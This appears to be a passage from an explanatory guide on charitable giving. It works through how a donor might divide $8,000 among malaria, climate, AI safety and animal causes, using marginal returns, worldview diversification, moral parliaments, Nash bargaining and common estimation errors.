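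Larger funders can reduce the advantage of giving early by spending more before the money from AI employees arrives. Coefficient Giving has said that it wants to spend faster for this reason. A small donor can do more good where larger funders hesitate to give. An extra dollar won't lose as much value at a group that expects no money from AI employees. If funding for the popular groups rises tenfold and an unpopular group's budget stays the same, her gift does more good at the unpopular group as long as it would have done more than a tenth as much good there before the increase.

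She still has to find out why other donors refused to fund a group. It may lack money because it threatens the donors who would normally support it, or because its plan is poor. Clean-energy advocacy may also miss out on the new donors' money, since the effective altruists likely to advise many of them rank climate change lower. Animal charities will probably get some of it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose non-profit funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support, according to KSL.

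If she gives to AI safety, her money may help most in the months before employees can give. A small group that has to renew a lease or keep a researcher in January can't use money from shares that its supporters might sell in May. She can ask each group how long its cash would last if no pledged money arrived, and what it would have to cut first.

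## How to divide a budget between the causes

The donor still has $8,000 and two hours a week to give, and she has rough figures for what they would achieve in each cause. She has to decide what to compare before she uses the figures.

### Causes or projects

Most effective altruists first pick a cause for its importance, tractability and neglectedness, then look for the best project within it. Rethink Priorities estimates that 98% of the movement's research on priorities in 2025 served one of these two steps, and only 2% compared projects directly across causes. It considers this a mistake, because donors fund specific projects, such as bednets or a lobbying campaign, rather than whole causes. Projects within a cause differ enormously in how much good they do and how likely they are to fail, so donors can overlook a good project because the rest of its cause looks poor. A ranking of causes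 also goes out of date when new funding changes how much good the next dollar does.

Suppose projects in one cause avert between 5 and 50 DALYs per $1,000, with an average of 20, while projects in another avert between 1 and 100, with an average of 10. A donor who picks the cause with the better average would miss the best project, which is in the second cause. If projects in the first cause instead averted between 1,000 and 10,000 DALYs per $1,000, all of them would beat every project in the second, so she could safely choose the cause first and read only about projects within it.

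A commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better*, the 2025 essay that made this argument, replied that effective altruists' research within causes already helps people compare causes. GiveWell, for instance, looked early on at popular causes such as education and found many unpromising. Comparing projects directly across causes also takes more information than most people have. Rethink Priorities itself compares eight funds instead of individual projects because it lacks the staff to examine each project. As a compromise, the donor can find the two best projects in each of the three causes and compare those six.

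### One charity or several

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997) that people should give everything to one charity. *Charitable Diversity* (2007) quotes his comparison with investing. Someone who buys Microsoft shares has made real progress towards owning some technology stocks, so it makes sense to buy something else next. A gift of $8,000 makes no such progress against malaria, so if malaria was the best use of the donor's first dollar, it is still the best use of her last.

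The mathematics is short. Let F be the good that three charities do together, and let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the good that the next dollar does at each. Small gifts of a, b and c dollars then add about

F₁ × a + F₂ × b + F₃ × c

If a donor has $8,000 to divide among three charities, and each does a fixed amount of good per dollar, the donor does the most good by giving all the money to the charity with the highest rate. This holds even when it is uncertain what each charity will achieve, because the rates can be expected values.

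The argument for giving everything to one charity assumes that the gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does there. If returns are logarithmic, an $8,000 gift lowers the value of the next dollar by 0.08% at a charity with a $10 million budget, by 1.6% at one with $500,000 and by 29% at one with $20,000. A donor gains from splitting only if her best options are almost equal or the charity is tiny. *The one charity theorem* adds that the argument may still apply to a whole class of charities even when it fails for each charity in the class. For example, she might divide her money among several tiny AI groups and still give nothing to malaria.

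*Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that caring about one charity's recipients doesn't mean caring less about another's. That is true, but the calculation depends only on how much good the next dollar does. The journalist Felix Salmon makes a better objection in *On giving to charity*, which is that the total a person gives isn't fixed. Suppose someone would give $10,000 if he could divide it equally between two causes, but only $8,000 if he had to choose one. Splitting then does more good if a dollar to the other cause does more than 60% as much good as a dollar to the one he would choose.

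Risk aversion is a weaker reason for a small donor to split, because other people already fund all the causes. A commenter on *Has your "EA worldview" changed over time?* says his work is a tiny part of humanity's highly diversified efforts, so he acts on his best guess. He thinks a large funder should hedge, mainly because the returns to specialising level off at that scale.

Other donors' plans can also matter. After Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell, a commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* suggested that GiveWell's other donors could support different health groups for a year, since the money covered most or all of the grants GiveWell expected to make in 2026. Another commenter replied that GiveWell would make more grants if it received more money. If so, the donor has no special reason to give elsewhere. To learn about other causes, she can read most groups' reports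 for free, and if she wants to follow a second group more closely, a gift of $100 will probably be enough.

### Shares for each worldview

Moral uncertainty is a better reason to split. The donor can't work out how much people who may never exist should count by learning more about malaria or AI. Suppose she is 80% confident that only people alive today count and 20% confident that longtermism is right. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several moral outlooks and spending each share on what is best by that outlook's standards. If she sets the shares in proportion to her confidence in each outlook, $6,400 goes to malaria and $1,600 to AI safety.

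Coefficient Giving adopted worldview diversification in 2016. *Worldview Diversification* describes it as putting significant resources behind every worldview the group finds highly plausible. Coefficient Giving gave two arguments for it. First, splitting the budget can do the most good in expectation if several worldviews are plausible and returns diminish steeply within each. Second, people with different values would probably agree to share resources if they had to choose principles without knowing whose side they would be on. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money, illustrates diminishing returns in its own *Worldview Diversification* with a hypothetical cause where ten times the money does only twice the good. Each dollar after the first tenth then does, on average, a ninth as much good as the dollars before it.

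Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, names four worldviews, which prioritise the wellbeing of people today, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific progress, and concern for animals. It acknowledges two objections to splitting a budget between them: an investor who knew which share would rise most would buy only that one, and donors can take bigger risks than investors because they have no equivalent of bankruptcy. Its main argument for splitting is that there may be no common scale for comparing the worldviews, a claim it calls controversial. It also says a small donor can sensibly focus on one area.

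The main flaw of dividing money by credence is that it ignores how much is at stake under each worldview. If two projects are nearly equal under one worldview, that worldview still determines how its whole share is spent, even if one of the projects is a thousand times better under another. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) therefore proposed considering the value at stake under each worldview as well as its credence.

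Averaging the scores takes account of the stakes, but it can let one worldview determine the whole allocation. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows this with a $10 million budget and two worldviews that both count future people. One has a credence of 20% and is neutral about risk, while the other has a credence of 80% and discounts the most extreme simulated results. Dividing the budget in proportion to credence sends $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio, a fund that works against pandemics. Averaging the scores sends all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because it scores about 10³¹ under the risk-neutral worldview, compared with 20,000 for GiveWell.

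Rethink Priorities concludes that the 80% credence in the sceptical worldview makes no practical difference. But Sentinel Bio scores about −5 × 10²⁹ under that worldview, because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful once the extreme benefits are removed. On these numbers, GiveWell would come first if the credence in the risk-neutral worldview were below about 4%. The AI fund in the same example would need a credence above 96% in the risk-neutral worldview just to get a positive average. Scores this sensitive to the treatment of rare outcomes are a poor basis for moving all the money.

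### Parliaments and bargains

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) represents worldviews as delegates who decide together how to fund a set of projects. With 100 delegates, the donor's beliefs would give 80 seats to the view that prioritizes people alive today and 20 to longtermism. Under majority voting, the 80 would send all $8,000 to malaria, and the other 20 would have no effect on the result.

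With three parties, a majority vote may never settle how to divide a budget. Suppose the health party has 45 seats, the AI safety party 35 and the animal party 20, and they have $8,000 to divide. The health party offers the animal party $3,000 and keeps $5,000. The AI safety party then offers the animal party $4,000 and keeps $4,000. The health party can reply by offering the AI safety party $4,500 and keeping $3,500, and the bidding can go on forever. The result therefore depends on the voting rules and on when the debate stops, which is the main flaw of a moral parliament.

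A bargaining approach seeks a deal that is better by each worldview's standards than the result without one. Suppose a dollar for malaria is worth 1 unit under a worldview focused on people alive today and 0.1 under longtermism. A dollar for AI safety is worth 0.1 under the first and 1 under the second, and a dollar for pandemic detection is worth 0.7 under both. The mathematician John Nash's rule is to calculate how much each worldview gains compared with having no deal, then choose the split that makes the product of the two gains largest.

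| | Malaria | AI safety | Pandemic detection | Value if only people alive today count | Value to longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $6,400 | $1,600 | $0 | 6,560 | 2,240 |
| Nash's rule | $4,400 | $0 | $3,600 | 6,920 | 2,960 |

The deal leads to a better outcome by the standards of both worldviews, even though the share of the budget assigned to the one most favorable to AI safety no longer funds it. Two real donors who disagree could make the same deal if each trusted the other to pay.

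The weakness of bargaining is that it needs a rule for what happens without a deal. If that rule gave the whole budget to the worldview with the higher credence, that worldview would gain nothing from bargaining, and all $8,000 would go to malaria. Rethink Priorities runs six methods and takes a weighted average of their results, which is sensible for a fund that expects to distribute millions. For $8,000, dividing by credence is easier to do and to check.

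### Time is different

A dollar does the same good whoever gives it, but the good done by an hour of work depends on who does it. Suppose an engineer who plans power grids thinks a dollar for AI safety does three times as much good as a dollar for climate policy. A climate group would have to pay $200,000 a year to replace him, while an AI safety group could replace him for $50,000, because he would be a beginner there. He therefore values a year of his work in AI safety at three times $50,000, or $150,000 of climate work, which is less than the $200,000 his climate work is worth. So he should keep working on climate and give his money to AI safety.

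Retraining might reverse this. If two years in the new field raised his value there to $100,000 a year, he would count that as $300,000 of climate work. He would lose $50,000 in each of the first two years and gain $100,000 in every later one, so the move would produce a net gain only if he stayed more than three years. His motivation therefore matters, because he may leave sooner if he finds the new work dull. If electricity regulators already trust his advice, his salary would understate the cost to the climate group of replacing him.

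The shortage of skilled people in AI safety can also change how to divide a budget. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Both sources are also recruiting, so they may exaggerate somewhat, but they describe the same shortage.

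### The donor's choice, worked three times

The donor works out what her $8,000 would do under three sets of beliefs. In the first, she counts only people alive today and has little trust in estimates of AI risk. In the second, she still counts only people alive today but puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%. In the third, she keeps that 5% and counts future people too.

| Input | Low trust in AI estimates | 5% AI risk | Longtermist |
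|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: cost per life saved | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Climate: cost per tonne averted | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Climate: tonnes per death | 9,318 | 9,318 | 9,318 |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 0.4% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of that chance removed by $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| People in each later century | Not counted | Not counted | 10 billion |
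| Extinction risk in each later century | Not counted | Not counted | 1% |
| Extinction risk from climate change | Not counted | Not counted | 0.1% |

The climate figures come from Bressler's cooler scenario and a typical estimate for a good advocacy group. In every version, she counts all the deaths Bressler projects, because heat mainly kills old people and everyone who will be over 75 in 2100 is already alive. For a longtermist, she adds Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change, spread as before over the next 2,000 billion tonnes of emissions.

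| $8,000 given to | Low trust in AI estimates | 5% AI risk | Longtermist, as a multiple of malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1.6 lives | 1.6 lives | 1 |
| Climate advocacy | 0.4 lives | 0.4 lives | about 2 |
| AI safety | 0.3 lives | 3.3 lives | about 400 |

Because she has low trust in the AI estimates, she gives the $8,000 to malaria. The AI figure is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk that money removes, and it would have to be six times larger to change her choice. She should still give the higher estimate some weight. AI safety would match malaria if she thought the second column had a 44% chance of being right. Climate advocacy would match malaria if it averted a tonne for about $0.54.

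With a 5% risk of catastrophe and nothing else changed, AI safety leads by a factor of two. The result now depends most on the share of that risk that $1 billion removes. If the share is below about 0.05%, malaria leads again. The range Clatterbuck reports for effective projects, 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion, would put AI safety anywhere from 0.7 to 66 lives, while GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life puts malaria between only 1.5 and 2.3. An hour questioning the AI group's plan is therefore worth much more to her than an hour refining the price of a bednet.

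For a longtermist, AI safety wins so easily that even with the first column's 0.4% it would be about 32 times ahead of malaria. This result depends on the value of the future. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the 400 would fall to 20. The result also depends on whether the gift lowers the risk or raises it. If AI safety work had a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount, malaria would win even with later risk at 1%. A longtermist should also consider other causes, since the pandemic fund in Rethink Priorities' risk-neutral example scores ten times as high as the AI fund.

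Suppose she gives these three sets of beliefs credences of 50%, 30% and 20%. If she treats each as a worldview with its own share of the budget, malaria and AI safety get $4,000 each. But the first two sets differ only about facts, so she can average their estimates, weighted five to three. The average for AI safety is 1.4 lives, just below malaria's 1.6, so malaria gets their combined 80%, or $6,400. AI safety gets the remaining $1,600, which is longtermism's share. This second method is better because estimates that differ only about facts are already on a common scale. It also reveals a difficulty for Coefficient Giving, whose worldviews combine moral beliefs with factual ones.

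### A volunteer and a foundation

A retired accountant has three hours a week to give and no money to spare. He could hand out leaflets for a climate campaign, which would otherwise pay someone $20 an hour, or keep the books of a small AI safety group, which would otherwise pay $60 an hour. He would save the campaign $60 a week or the AI group $180. If a researcher paid $75 an hour has to spend an hour a week helping him, the AI group still saves $105. He should choose the bookkeeping unless he thinks a dollar does at least 1.75 times as much good in climate work as in AI safety. If he had no accounting skill, he might do $60 worth of odd jobs for the AI group and take up $75 worth of its time, which would leave it $15 a week worse off.

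If the donor in the running example could earn $30 an hour after tax in her two hours a week, she could give an extra $3,120 a year to whichever cause she thinks best. Volunteering for that cause does more good only if her work is worth more than $30 an hour to a group working on it.

A foundation with $100 million can't use Landsburg's argument, because its own grants change how much good the next dollar does. Suppose it finds a part of AI safety that receives $20 million a year, where the next dollar does three times as much good as in health. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does equal good in both once that work receives $60 million, so the foundation should give $40 million to it and $60 million to health. If another funder gives the same work $40 million first, the foundation should give all $100 million to health.

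Coefficient Giving (2025) used similar reasoning to set its support for GiveWell, choosing a range that should make its own least cost-effective grants about as good as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It says staff time is the main limit on its impact. A foundation in that position may do more good by hiring another grantmaker than by refining the split.

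### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to compare the best of one cause with the average of another. The cheapest malaria programme in GiveWell's figures saves a life for $3,500. A typical carbon credit costs $44 for each tonne actually averted, or about $410,000 per death averted in Bressler's cooler scenario, so climate work looks 117 times worse. A good climate advocacy group that averts a tonne for $2 is only about five times worse. A comparison between a particular charity and a whole field is a warning sign of this mistake.

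Estimates can also go wrong by using average costs in place of marginal ones. For its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities used one estimate that a campaign group helped 11 caged hens per dollar, based on all the group's spending on cage-free work in 2025. A commenter pointed out that the fund needed to know what the next dollar would do. Laura Duffy agreed, and explained that she had cut a second estimate by 70% to allow for diminishing returns but had found only average figures to start from. A reader can spot this error by checking whether someone has divided past results by past spending and then multiplied by the size of a new gift.

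Some calculations count the same benefit more than once. Five groups may each claim all 10 million tonnes of emissions that a climate law averts, so a donor who adds up their reports gets 50 million. A spreadsheet also double-counts if it has one row for deaths averted and another for the years of life saved by averting them. If the claimed benefits add up to more than the whole problem, some of them have been counted more than once.

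False precision is harder to notice because exact numbers look careful. Ranking a charity that saves a life for $4,000 above one that does it for $4,500 makes little sense when the local death rate could be double or half the estimate. If varying the least certain input within its plausible range changes the ranking, the donor can treat the options as tied and choose on other grounds.

The most tempting error is to choose inputs that give the answer the donor wants. Suppose she hoped to fund AI safety, but the first version gave it only 0.3 lives. If she assumed that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the result would rise to 2.6 lives and put AI safety ahead of malaria. Each input would still look defensible. The sign of this error is that the revisions all help one cause and stop once it leads. She can guard against it by writing down her inputs before calculating, then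 asking a friend who prefers another cause to set the value of the least certain one.
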